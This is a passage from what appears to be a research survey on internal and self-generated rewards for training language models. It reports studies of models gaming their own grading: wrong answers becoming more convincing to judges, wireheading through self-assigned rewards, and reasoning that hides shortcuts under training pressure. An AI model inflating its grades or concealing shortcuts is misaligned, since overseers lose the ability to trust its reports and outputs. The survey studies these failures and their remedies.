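The figure of 500 is close to the size at which He and colleagues saw collapse, but it isn't a prediction of their result. Ding chose λ = 0.1 for the simulations and hasn't measured it in a language model. Doubling λ would cut the critical number to a quarter. The critical value of 2.6 also came from fitting simulations, which gave values between 2.1 and 3.6 in different settings.

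The simulations separate sharpening from collapse. The original vote was right on 80 percent of problems. Below the critical number, accuracy stayed near 80 percent as the model became more certain. Above it, every problem ended with the same answer and accuracy fell to 50 percent, while the vote reward rose to 0.999.

### The small Transformer experiment

Ding then trained a two-layer Transformer to decide whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. The model trained briefly on labels, then only on votes. The architecture of one version removed the shared push, and Ding could add back a push of known strength.

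| Network | Runs that collapsed |
|---|---|
| No shared push | 0 of 168 |
| Weak push added | 132 of 168 |
| Strong push added | 335 of 336 |
| Ordinary network | 190 of 252 |

This is strong evidence that the shared push caused collapse in this task. The ordinary network also collapsed more often when it had more training problems or when the starting model was less certain. One of these networks collapsed in none of six runs with 16 problems and in all six with 512 or more.

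The experiment didn't confirm that the formula can predict a critical size. Ding measured each network before training and used a simulation to predict whether most runs would collapse. The predictions were right in 71 percent of cases, while always predicting collapse would have been right in 73 percent. The simulation was better at ranking networks by risk, but it underestimated how often they collapsed. One network started so confident that the theory predicted almost no growth in the shared push, yet 17 of its 42 runs collapsed. The prediction ignores that the connections between problems can change during training, but Ding found that this explains only some of the errors.

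Ding also tested a proposed remedy, which was to reward the network for using both answers equally often overall. The network stopped giving the same answer to every problem, but its accuracy still fell to chance because it learned an arbitrary rule that divided the problems evenly. A developer who monitored only the variety of answers would have missed this failure. Ding hasn't tested pretrained language models, so we don't yet know whether this race explains He and colleagues' results.

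### When the environment also gives a reward

Some agents, such as the one in Self-Guide, receive an environment reward as well as an internal one, which changes the sharpening calculation. Suppose an agent follows a wrong strategy with probability 0.60, the right one with probability 0.30 and others with probability 0.10. Success earns 1, using the most common strategy earns a bonus of 0.5, and β is 1. To keep the comparison simple, assume the wrong strategy keeps its bonus in both rounds.

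| Rounds | Wrong strategy | Right strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.56 |

With the internal reward alone, the probability of the right strategy would have fallen to 0.22 after one round. The environment reward reverses this trend because it is larger than the agreement bonus. The sharpening theorem therefore doesn't imply that training on a mixed reward must lead to collapse.

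However, this calculation averages over all possible attempts, while GRPO compares only a few at a time. If the agent succeeds in 1 percent of attempts, about 92 percent of groups of eight contain no success. In those groups, the internal reward alone determines the update, however small its weight. Sharpening could make a common but useless strategy more common and successes rarer, leaving more groups without an outside signal. In Self-Guide, Wang and colleagues wait before counting the labels. This delay may help partly because an agent that already succeeds fairly often has fewer groups with no success.

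*TraPO* gives some evidence that outside information can stabilise internal rewards, but it uses true labels on some problems and agreement on the rest, while Self-Guide uses the outcome of every attempt. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that simply adding an internal reward to the task's reward can distort learning. Zhao and colleagues left combinations of the two rewards to later work, and Zuo and colleagues did the same for agent tasks.

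Confidence may also be a worse guide in agent tasks than in mathematics. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents in ALFWorld that commit too strongly to plausible actions and get stuck in loops. An agent that keeps opening and closing the same drawer may be very certain of its next action. A reward for low entropy could reinforce the loop, much as it led He and colleagues' model to repeat text. *Productive State-Space Exploration* instead uses an internal reward that penalises such steps.

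Voting needs answers that can be compared, which many agent tasks lack. Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Induced Outcome Potential*, adapt it to agents that search for information before answering. They group final answers with the same meaning and weight each group by its frequency and by how well the search results support it:

weight of answer group c ∝ (share of attempts) · e^(η · support)

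Here η sets how much the evidence counts. Suppose a wrong answer appears in 60 percent of attempts and has a support score of 0.2, while the right answer appears in 40 percent and has a score of 0.7. With η = 1, the right answer gets about 52 percent of the weight. So search results can overturn a wrong majority, unless the results themselves are misleading.

Each turn then earns a reward for making the attempt's own final answer more likely, multiplied by that answer's weight. A turn that leads towards a wrong answer can still earn a positive reward, but the reward is smaller if the answer has little support. On seven search benchmarks, the method did better than other methods without answer keys, and its average score approached that of training with true answers. A separate language model judges the support, so the reward does not come entirely from the agent itself. *Intrinsic Credit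 Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) instead rewards each turn for increasing the agent's belief in the correct answer, which a developer must know in advance.

### How to test for sharpening in agents

An experiment could look for sharpening before success rates collapse. Researchers would first sample 64 attempts per task from the untrained agent and identify its most common strategy, such as which object it fetches and where it takes it. They would then separate tasks on which this strategy usually works from those on which it usually fails but another strategy occasionally succeeds. From the same starting model, they would train agents under five conditions:

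| Condition | Environment reward | Internal reward |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | Always | Never |
| Internal only | Never | Always |
| Both | Always | Always |
| Internal reward for near misses | Always | Only in groups without a success |
| Internal reward alongside successes | Always | Only in groups with at least one success |

If the mixed reward causes sharpening, adding it should make the original strategy more common on both kinds of task, which would help on the first and hurt on the second. If the damage comes from groups without a success, it should appear in the fourth condition but not the fifth. An internal reward that tracks real progress should instead make the rare successful strategy more common, even on tasks where the agent originally preferred a failing one.

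The researchers should repeat the experiment with 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 tasks. He and colleagues kept the number of steps fixed, so they trained on each problem fewer times when the set was larger. A second series should keep visits per task fixed, to separate the effect of adding tasks from the effect of repeating them less. Training should continue long after the outcome-only agent stops improving, because votes and true answers gave similar results early on. If training stayed stable at every size with the mixed reward but collapsed with the internal reward alone, the environment reward would be correcting the internal reward enough for those tasks.

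## Whether a model can grade its own work without inflating the grade

Rewards based on confidence or voting don't depend on examining an answer's content. A model can also read its own answer and write a grade, much as Self-Guide's agent labels each step. A written grade can reflect a specific mistake that a vote would miss, but training on such grades can raise them without improving the answers.

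### Self-rewarding language models

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had one model write answers and grade them. They argued that a frozen reward model limits how far a policy can improve, whereas a model that judges itself can become a better judge as it learns. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. A model had written the example grades, but the researchers kept only those that ranked the answers as people had.

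In each round, a fixed model wrote new prompts. The model in training then wrote four answers to each prompt and graded every answer three times, from 0 to 5, on criteria such as relevance and clarity. The answers with the highest and lowest average grades became a preference pair.

The update used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO minimises the preference loss introduced earlier, but replaces the reward model's score with the policy's implicit reward, β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)). This raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

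| | After fine-tuning | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo (%) | 9.9 | 15.4 | 20.4 |
| Pairs of answers ranked as people ranked them (%) | 78.7 | 80.4 | 81.7 |
| Accuracy on school mathematics, GSM8K (%) | 60.3 | 59.3 | 57.7 |

The model's judgements agreed with people's more often after each round of self-training, without new human examples, but the total gain was only 3 points. Earlier training on human-checked examples had raised agreement much more, from 65.1 to 78.7 percent. The test used answers written by people, so it doesn't measure how well the model judged its own latest answers, which were the ones it learned from.

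The model's answers became 2.3 times as long over the two rounds. Yuan and colleagues note that longer answers tend to get better ratings, so length may explain some of the increase in win rate, as judged by GPT-4. Blind comparisons by the researchers on 50 prompts also favoured the later versions, which suggests that the answers did improve. The process still relied on another model, Claude 2, whose judgements determined when to stop training in each round.

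Yuan and colleagues left open whether a model could exploit its own grading. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that a judge that stops improving leads to reward hacking, so Meta-Rewarding, a later method, also has the model grade its own grades. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that earlier self-rewarding methods do poorly in mathematics, and has the model judge single reasoning steps instead. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offers theoretical guarantees, but its self-reward is the log-probability of an answer, which measures confidence and involves no written grade.

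Written self-grading assumes that a model's verdict on an answer it can see is a usable substitute for knowing whether the answer is correct.

### A hidden check on the judge

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested this assumption with self-play, in which one model answers questions, judges its answers and learns from its own verdicts. In each round, a Qwen3 model wrote four answers to each of 128 GSM8K questions, using a short format that suppressed its reasoning and kept its accuracy low. The same model then judged each answer, seeing the question and the brief working but no reference answer. It accepted answers that it scored at least 0.5 out of 1, and DPO trained it to prefer accepted answers to rejected ones.

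Zhou compared every final answer on a separate set of test questions with the correct answer. The judge never saw the results and training never used them, so they could show whether more answers were correct when the judge accepted more.

The judge-truth gap is the share of answers that the judge accepts minus the share that are correct. Let a be the policy's accuracy and, as before, let T and F be the shares of correct and wrong answers that the judge accepts. The judge then accepts aT + (1 − a)F of all answers, so

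gap = (1 − a)F − a(1 − T)

The gap grows when the judge accepts wrong answers and shrinks when it rejects correct ones. Because F can't exceed 1, the gap can't exceed 1 − a, the share of answers that are wrong. A judge with no gap can still be inaccurate. If half of the answers are correct, a judge that accepts 70 percent of the correct ones and 30 percent of the wrong ones has no gap, yet it misjudges 30 percent of all answers.

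The table shows the results for a 4B model on 1,319 test questions, averaged over three training runs.

| | Before self-play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that the judge accepts (%) | 71.6 | 93.8 |
| Correct answers (%) | 20.9 | 20.2 |
| Judge-truth gap (points) | about 51 | about 74 |

The judge accepted far more answers after self-play, although no more answers were correct. Self-play widened the gap between the acceptance rate and the share of correct answers by about 23 percentage points, but more than two thirds of the final gap existed before training. The share of accepted answers that were correct fell from about 28 percent to about 21 percent. Since 20 percent of all answers were correct, acceptance had become almost useless as a sign of correctness.

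Either the judge had become more lenient or the wrong answers had become more convincing. To find out, Zhou used the original judge, with its parameters frozen, to grade the new answers to 128 questions. The judge's false-positive rate rose from 65 to 89 percent for the 4B model and from 44 to 93 percent for an 8B model. The wrong answers had therefore become more convincing. They were shorter on average and looked orderly, but contained arithmetic errors.

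As a control, Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of answers the judge accepted. The gap changed by less than 1 point, so the inflation came from rewarding the judge's approval, not from DPO. Accuracy rose by 3 points in the control, while it stayed about the same over five rounds of self-play. Because even perfect rewards improved accuracy so little, the experiment is better evidence that self-grading can inflate grades than that it can never improve accuracy.

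### Wrong answers that convince other judges

A separate judge might catch these errors. Zhou asked several other models to judge the 4B policy's answers from before and after self-play. The table shows the percentage of answers each judge accepted for one training run.

| Judge | Wrong answers, before | Wrong answers, after | Correct answers, before | Correct answers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
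| Qwen3-4B, the policy's own model | 65.1 | 90.6 | 96.4 | 96.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5 | 83.3 | 94.5 | 93.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9 | 76.6 | 94.6 | 93.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0 | 56.8 | 75.0 | 65.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4 | 91.8 | 97.1 | 96.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 43.8 | 55.2 | 74.9 | 63.8 |

All the judges accepted more wrong answers after self-play, although the policy had trained only against its own verdicts. Llama was the strictest but also rejected many correct answers, so after self-play its verdicts barely distinguished correct answers from wrong ones. A judge with separate parameters can therefore still share the policy's mistakes. But all of these judges were prompted general language models. Zhou didn't test a reward model trained on task outcomes, such as Choudhury's AgentPRM.

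Requiring all three model families to accept an answer helped little. For example, if half of the wrong answers look convincing, and each of three judges accepts 90 percent of these but only 10 percent of the rest, then each judge accepts half of all wrong answers. If their mistakes were unrelated, all three would accept only 0.5³ = 12.5 percent. But because the same answers tend to fool every judge, all three would accept 0.9³ ≈ 73 percent of the convincing ones and almost none of the others, or about 36 percent of all wrong answers. If self-play then made 90 percent of the wrong answers convincing, that share would rise to about 66 percent.

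Zhou proves a general version of this argument. If one shared impression of plausibility drives all the judges, they can't reliably reject answers that all of them find plausible under any voting rule in which an extra vote to accept never counts against an answer. The judges' errors overlapped less in the experiment than in the example above. All three accepted 581 wrong answers, compared with about 497 if their errors had been independent, so most of the ensemble's failure came from how often each judge erred on its own.

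Training against the ensemble raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41 to 73 percent. The share accepted by a 14B judge that had no part in the training also rose, from 56 to 85 percent. Training a Qwen policy against a Llama judge left a gap of 40 points, compared with 61 for the 4B policy that judged itself. This fits Lu and colleagues' finding that models check other families' answers better than their own, but a 40-point gap is still far too large for a reliable reward.

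### Making the judge answer first

Zhou suspected that seeing an answer biases the judge towards it. Even when told to recompute the answer independently and reject the policy's answer if uncertain, the judge still accepted 71.9 percent of wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing, and counted an acceptance only if the two answers matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2 percent, even though the policy's answer was visible throughout. With a Llama judge, the same rule brought the rate to 3.5 percent.

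Under this rule, the judge can accept a wrong answer only if it has made the same mistake itself. If s is the judge's accuracy on the problems that the policy got wrong, then

F ≤ 1 − s

The 4B model solved about 93 percent of the problems as a judge, which sets an upper limit of 7 percent. The measured rate was lower because the judge's mistakes rarely matched the policy's.

Zhou also used this kind of check as the training reward and hid the policy's answer while the judge solved the problem. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. Accuracy stayed about the same, as it did when the model judged itself in the ordinary way.

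However, this remedy works only if the judge can solve the problem. On programming tasks, Zhou had judges choose the best of 16 programs and measured the gap between their verdicts and hidden test results. Having the judge commit to its own solution first reduced the gap from 38 to 23 points for an 8B judge, but increased it from 59 to 64 points for a 1.7B judge, whose solutions were mostly wrong.

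If the judge and the policy are equally capable, the remedy also works much like voting. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer in 60 percent of its attempts and the right one in 30 percent. A second, independent attempt would match the wrong answer 60 percent of the time, so that answer would usually earn more reward than the right one. This is consistent with the bound, because s is 0.30 and F can be as high as 0.70. Zhou's experiments largely avoided the problem because the same 4B model solved 93 percent of problems as a judge but only about 20 percent as a policy with its reasoning suppressed. A policy that already reasons freely couldn't get a judge so much more capable than itself from the same model.

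The rule also needs answers that can be compared exactly, and Zhou leaves open-ended tasks to future work. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for questions about people's feelings and intentions, where several answers may seem plausible. For each pair of answers, a frozen copy of the original policy writes tests that would favour one over the other. For example, if "Nice job" could be praise or sarcasm, a test might check whether the speaker's tone contradicts the words. The frozen copy then looks for this evidence in the recording or text, and the best-supported answer earns the reward.

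Ong and colleagues trained a 9B Qwen3.5 model without correct answers and compared this method with ordinary self-judging. The table shows the change in score from the untrained model, in points, averaged over three runs.

| Reward | Intentions | Sentiment | Humour | User preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy's own verdict | +2.1 | +2.5 | −2.7 | +2.0 |
| Comparative evidence tests | +3.2 | +6.1 | +6.4 | +30.7 |

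The gain didn't require a stronger judge, since a copy of the original policy produced the tests. The way a model has to justify its verdict can therefore matter a great deal, even when no one can supply the correct answer. These experiments don't measure how much the gap between acceptance and accuracy grows as training continues.

### When the inflation is small or absent

The size of the gap in Zhou's main experiment depended heavily on suppressing the policy's reasoning. When the 4B policy could reason at length, or when it answered factual questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark, its accuracy was high and the gap was small.

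| Setting | Accuracy before self-play (%) | Largest possible gap (points) | Gap after self-play (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, reasoning suppressed | 20.9 | 79.1 | 73.5 |
| 8B, reasoning suppressed | 32.0 | 68.0 | 62.0 |
| 4B, full reasoning | 83.6 | 16.4 | 8.6 |
| 4B, factual questions | 89.3 | 10.7 | −4.1 |

With full reasoning, the judge still accepted 54 percent of wrong answers after self-play. The gap was small because there were few wrong answers to accept, so the same judge could inflate its grades much more if the policy moved on to harder problems. The full-reasoning result also comes from a single run.

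Training didn't always cause inflation. Zhou ran self-play five times with a 12B Gemma model that started at 24 percent accuracy. In three runs, acceptance rose from about 65 percent to 81–86 percent, while accuracy hardly changed. In the other two, neither acceptance nor the false-positive rate increased. A developer who tried the method only once might therefore see no problem.

Zhou tested the remedy on three of these Gemma runs and found no inflation. But one of the three hadn't shown inflation under ordinary judging, so only two show that the remedy prevented it. The judge in these tests was also a separate Qwen model, with 2,048 tokens for its solution instead of the ordinary judge's 256. The different model and additional reasoning may therefore have contributed to the improvement, along with answering first.

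Most of the self-play experiments used school mathematics, but grades can also become misleading in programming, even without training. When a 1.7B model chose among its own programs, it overrated its choices by 20 points with one candidate and by 59 with 16. The share of chosen programs that passed the hidden tests rose only from 27 to 29 percent. Having more candidates mainly made the judge more likely to find a wrong program that it would accept. The wording of the prompt also affected the grades. A Llama judge underrated the chosen programs by 11 points under strict instructions and overrated the same programs by 72 under lenient ones.

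By contrast, self-verification remained useful in He and colleagues' experiments with Countdown, where checking an expression takes only simple arithmetic. Using a model's own verdict as a reward seems safest when the model can check conclusively whether the answer is right, and riskiest when it can judge only by how convincing the answer looks.

### Grades that determine the reward

In Zhou's experiments, the policy learned which answers to prefer from the judge's verdicts. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) tested a more direct incentive by making a model's grade for itself its entire reward. Wireheading means manipulating the measurement of a reward instead of doing what the reward is supposed to measure.

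They first prove that inflation pays under simple assumptions. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and later rewards count for less by a factor of γ per step. A model that always gives itself the top grade receives

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ)

Suppose honest work earns at most r per step on average, where r is below 1. One honest step followed by the most rewarding behaviour possible is worth at most r + γ/(1 − γ). If the model always gives itself the top grade instead, it earns at least 1 − r more. The proof assumes that the model can always give itself the top grade and that nothing else affects the reward.

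Africa and Ting then trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B for 500 rounds under three conditions:

- **Control:** the model only answered, and an outside score was the reward.
- **Honest:** the model answered and graded itself, but the outside score was still the reward.
- **Selfgrade:** the model answered and graded itself, and its own grade was the reward.

The tasks were single-digit arithmetic, judging whether a film review was positive, and summarising a news article in one sentence. On summaries, the Llama model's reward under Selfgrade rose to about 0.95, but its measured accuracy was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 under Control.

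On summaries, inflation (the average grade minus the average accuracy) was about 0.92 under Selfgrade, where the model's grade was its reward, and 0.55 under Honest. Accuracy was word overlap with a reference summary, which can be low even for a good summary. Some of the 0.55 may therefore come from the accuracy measure rather than from overconfidence. Both conditions used the same measure, so the 0.37 difference between them is better evidence that making the grade the reward caused inflation.

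The effect was smaller on film reviews, where inflation under Selfgrade was about 0.20. When the grade didn't affect the reward, inflation was close to zero or negative on both arithmetic and reviews. Mistral reached 75 percent accuracy on arithmetic under Selfgrade but inflated its grades, so a model can do a task fairly well and still overrate itself.

Africa and Ting conclude that separating grades from rewards reduces grade inflation, but they warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades for other reasons, such as to influence whether developers release it. Their experiment used only small models and short tasks, and no condition rewarded accurate grades. In the Honest condition, a good answer earned the same reward whatever grade the model gave it.

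### Rewarding accurate self-assessment

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) noticed that a model asked to write a proof and assess it in one go tended to claim success even when a separate verifier easily found mistakes. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, they therefore reward a model for assessing its own proofs accurately.

They first trained the verifier. Mathematical experts scored proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound with minor errors, and 0 for fundamentally flawed. The verifier learned to describe a proof's problems and predict its score. For a predicted score s′ and an expert score s, it earned

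R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

A verifier can give a proof the right score for the wrong reason, for example by reporting a nonexistent mistake in a proof that has a real one. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, a meta-verifier, on expert ratings of the verifier's explanations. It checks whether the reported problems exist and justify the score. Adding its rating to the verifier's reward raised the average quality of the explanations, as measured by the meta-verifier itself, from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the verifier's scores less accurate.

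The proof-writing model, called the generator, must write a proof, then an analysis of it and a score for itself. The verifier supplies the proof's score s and rates the analysis. With R_meta for that rating and s′ now for the generator's own score, the reward for a correctly formatted response is

R = 0.76 s + 0.24 (1 − |s′ − s|) R_meta

The table shows the rewards when the analysis receives the top rating.

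| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A generator that writes a flawed proof receives a reward of 0.24 if it admits the flaw and 0 if it claims the proof is correct. A correct proof receives a much higher reward, so the generator does best by finding and fixing mistakes before giving a final answer, rather than just admitting them.

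The formula also gives the higher expected reward to whichever verdict is more likely. Suppose a proof is either fully correct, with probability q, or worthless. Claiming success earns q on average, while admitting failure earns 0.76q + 0.24(1 − q), so claiming success earns more only if q is above 0.5. RetroAgent's reward for predicting success lacks this property because it is zero after a failure, whether or not the agent recognises the failure.

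To test whether the self-assigned scores were useful, Shao and colleagues had the generator write and revise 32 proofs for each of 31 Olympiad-level problems. The verifier rated the proofs that the generator scored highest as much better than the generator's average proof. In a larger search, the final model wrote proofs, checked each one 64 times and used the criticisms to revise them. It solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Human experts graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the model's own scores.

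The system still relies on outside judgement during training. The first verifier was trained on expert scores, and it checked whether the generator's self-assessment was accurate. In the last two rounds, automatic labels from repeated checks replaced new expert labels, after quality checks showed that the automatic labels agreed well with experts. The results show that a model can learn to assess its own work usefully when a trained verifier corrects it. The experiments don't include a generator trained without the self-assessment reward, so the contribution of that reward can't be separated from that of better proof scores.

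### Training on a model's written reasoning

A reward can also change how a model describes its behaviour without improving the behaviour. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run in which the model's written reasoning could affect its reward. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the measurements.

During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

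In a similar run where the reasoning no longer affected training, the frequency of shortcut-related terms stayed about the same throughout. This supports the explanation that direct pressure on the reasoning suppressed discussion of shortcuts, though the run was small and wasn't part of any production model.

### What this means for rewarded self-guidance

Self-Guide puts a similar pressure on written text, since a negative label lowers the agent's reward by 0.1 and a positive one raises it by 0.1. An agent can avoid the penalty for opening the same drawer twice by not reopening it or by labelling the repetition positive. Google's result makes the second outcome plausible, but Google's run put pressure on free-form reasoning, while Self-Guide scores only the label and not the written reason.

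Inflated labels would also weaken the guidance, because an agent that labels every step positive gets no warning from its labels when it is stuck. Its written reason might still help, for example by noting that the cloth is still dirty. The reward could then undermine the guidance, which produced about two thirds of the method's gain.

Zhou's formula gives one reason to delay the reward, as Self-Guide does. If only 20 percent of an agent's steps are useful, the share it labels positive can exceed the useful share by up to 80 percentage points, but once 80 percent are useful, the difference can't exceed 20 points. Waiting until the agent is more competent therefore limits how far its labels can overstate its progress on average. The agent may still miss bad steps, as Zhou's judge missed more than half of the wrong answers even when accuracy was high.

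None of these studies shows that Self-Guide's labels became inflated. Its agents also received an environment reward, which Zhou's self-play and the Selfgrade condition lacked, and their labels counted for only 40 of 100 training steps. The agents completed more tasks when their labels counted, and generous grading can't explain the reported gains because the environment determined whether each task succeeded. Zhou's policy, by contrast, got better grades without getting more answers right. But an agent could inflate its grades and still improve, as Mistral did on arithmetic, so a higher success rate doesn't show how many bad steps the agent labelled positive.

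*DeepSeekMath-V2* suggests another option, rewarding the agent's self-guidance when its labels are accurate rather than when they are positive. A separate verifier could label each step, and the agent would earn a reward for agreeing with it. The agent would no longer benefit directly from labelling a wasted step positive, but developers would again have to train and update a separate model. A simpler version could ask the agent to predict at the end of an attempt whether it had succeeded, and reward a correct prediction equally after success and failure. The outcome in the environment would be enough to check that prediction without a separate verifier, but not to check the label on each step.

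## What evidence would show that an internal reward can be trusted

When people call an internal reward trustworthy, they can mean that its labels match how well each step went, that rewarding the agent according to those labels produces a better agent, or that the labels stay accurate after many such updates.

A reward's accuracy, usefulness in training and resistance to exploitation do not follow from one another. Training can be slow even with a perfectly accurate reward, and a random reward can raise a policy's test scores. Choudhury's reward model improved his agent for hundreds of steps before the agent began to exploit the model's errors.

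### Why an accurate reward can be a poor teacher

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define a reward model's accuracy as the share of answer pairs that it ranks correctly. This measure ignores how far apart the scores are, but training depends on those distances. If all the answers that a policy usually writes get nearly the same score, an update has little reason to favour any of them. Razin and colleagues measure the spread with the reward variance:

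E[(r(y) − mean score)²]

where r(y) is the score of an answer y sampled from the policy.

Suppose an agent is equally likely to complete the cloth task, get halfway or achieve nothing. Judge A ranks these attempts correctly but gives them almost equal scores. Judge B wrongly scores the attempt that achieved nothing above the half-finished one.

| Attempt | True reward | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
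| Completes the task | 1 | 0.51 | 1 |
| Gets halfway | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Achieves nothing | 0 | 0.49 | 0.5 |
| *Pairs ranked correctly* | | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| *Reward variance* | | 0.00007 | 0.17 |

If training adjusts the probability of each attempt separately, the average true reward at first rises in proportion to

Σ (true reward − its mean) × (judge's score − its mean)

The sum is 0.01 for judge A and 0.25 for judge B, so the agent initially improves 25 times as fast with judge B, even though B is less accurate.

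Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power of −1/3. If the variance is one thousandth as large, this minimum time is ten times as long. The proof assumes very small updates and exact gradients, which real training only approximates.

Razin and colleagues then trained a 2.8B Pythia model as the policy, using a strong reward model in place of human preferences as the "true" reward. They trained several weaker reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from a public data set. Another reward model was perfectly accurate by construction, because it kept the true reward's ranking of answers but shrank the differences between their scores. They put all the rewards on the same overall scale.

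| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers (%) | Accuracy on public answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| Trained only on public answers | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |
| True reward with smaller differences | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |

The perfectly accurate reward, whose scores differed only slightly between answers, improved the policy much more slowly than the less accurate models did. In the first couple of passes through the data, one learned model worked better than the true reward. The gain in true reward after one pass correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. A combination of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. These figures come from only a handful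 of reward models, one of which the researchers designed to be accurate but slow to improve the policy.

Accuracy mattered more in longer training, where the gains from learned rewards levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed. High variance didn't make up for inaccuracy. One public reward model had the highest variance for every policy, and training on it raised its own score the most, but its errors meant that it didn't produce the largest true gains.

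The best reward model also differed from policy to policy, and training worked poorly with models that were accurate only on the public answers. A test of Self-Guide's labels should therefore use the current agent's own attempts and report both how often the labels are right and how much they differ between attempts.

GRPO changes this example because it divides by the standard deviation. If judge A's scores were the only reward, the advantages would be 1.22, 0 and −1.22, and the small differences between scores would no longer slow training. Self-Guide, however, adds the labels to the environment reward before dividing. Small differences between label totals would therefore hardly matter in a group with both successes and failures, but in a group of failures GRPO would turn them into full-sized advantages, whether or not they were accurate.

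### Gains from rewards that contain no information

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) show why a rise in test scores is weak evidence that a reward can be trusted. They trained models on mathematics problems with GRPO, replacing the usual reward for correct answers with progressively worse ones. The table shows how much Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on MATH-500 from its starting score of 49.4 percent.

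| What earns the reward | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common of 64 answers sampled before training | 27.1 |
| An answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Nothing, since each response has a 50 percent chance of a reward | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

A researcher who tested a new internal reward only on this model could have mistaken a 20-point gain for evidence that the reward worked.

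The gains depended on the test and on the model. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models' training data, rewarding correct answers clearly worked best, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points. Llama and OLMo models gained little from the spurious rewards or got worse. Shao and colleagues also tried TTRL, the voting method of Zuo and colleagues, on ten models. It consistently helped the Qwen models but rarely helped the others.

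They traced much of the effect to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's existing tendency to write Python code, which it did in 65 percent of its solutions even though it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output. Its answers were correct in 60.9 percent of the solutions with code and 28.0 percent of those without. Training on random rewards raised the share of solutions with code to 95.6 percent.

Two further experiments support this explanation. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy from 49.4 to 64.4 percent without training, while the same sentence lowered an 8B Llama model's accuracy from 36.8 to 15.2 percent. When Shao and colleagues rewarded the correct format only in solutions without Python, the gain disappeared. Rewards for wrong answers still helped under this restriction, so code can't be the whole explanation.

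Random rewards push each habit up and down equally often, but GRPO's clipping rule can upset this balance. If the rule stops pushing a token once its probability has changed by 20 percent, a token with a probability of 0.9 has a lower limit of 0.72 and an upper limit of 1.08. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the rule never stops that token's rise. Over many updates, the policy can drift towards what it already tended to write. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain, though individual runs still improved or declined by chance.

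The first version of the paper left the exact mechanism open. In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues give the clipping bias as the explanation, but other researchers disagree. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, describes the question as open and presents two rival accounts. One is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) supports this account. Given the first 60 percent of a problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6 percent of MATH-500 problems, compared with 3.8 percent for an 8B Llama model. The other account is that strong models generally gain from random rewards and that the clipping bias is too small to matter.

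*Mirage or Method?* (2025) also found that spurious rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of task, even though the model almost never wrote code. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two versions of one OLMo-2 model on the same responses with the same random rewards, 16 times per group. One version gained more on average. Lucky rewards can't explain the difference, so it must come from the models. The result of a control run on one model may therefore not hold even for another version of that model.

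Low starting scores can also exaggerate the gains from training. Shao and colleagues found that adding meaningless placeholder text to the prompt could considerably raise Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score before training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers with official or standardised results, and they question the baselines in papers including Shao and colleagues' *Spurious Rewards*. Experimenters should therefore look for the ordinary prompt that works best for the untrained model before measuring what training adds.

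### Testing the step labels

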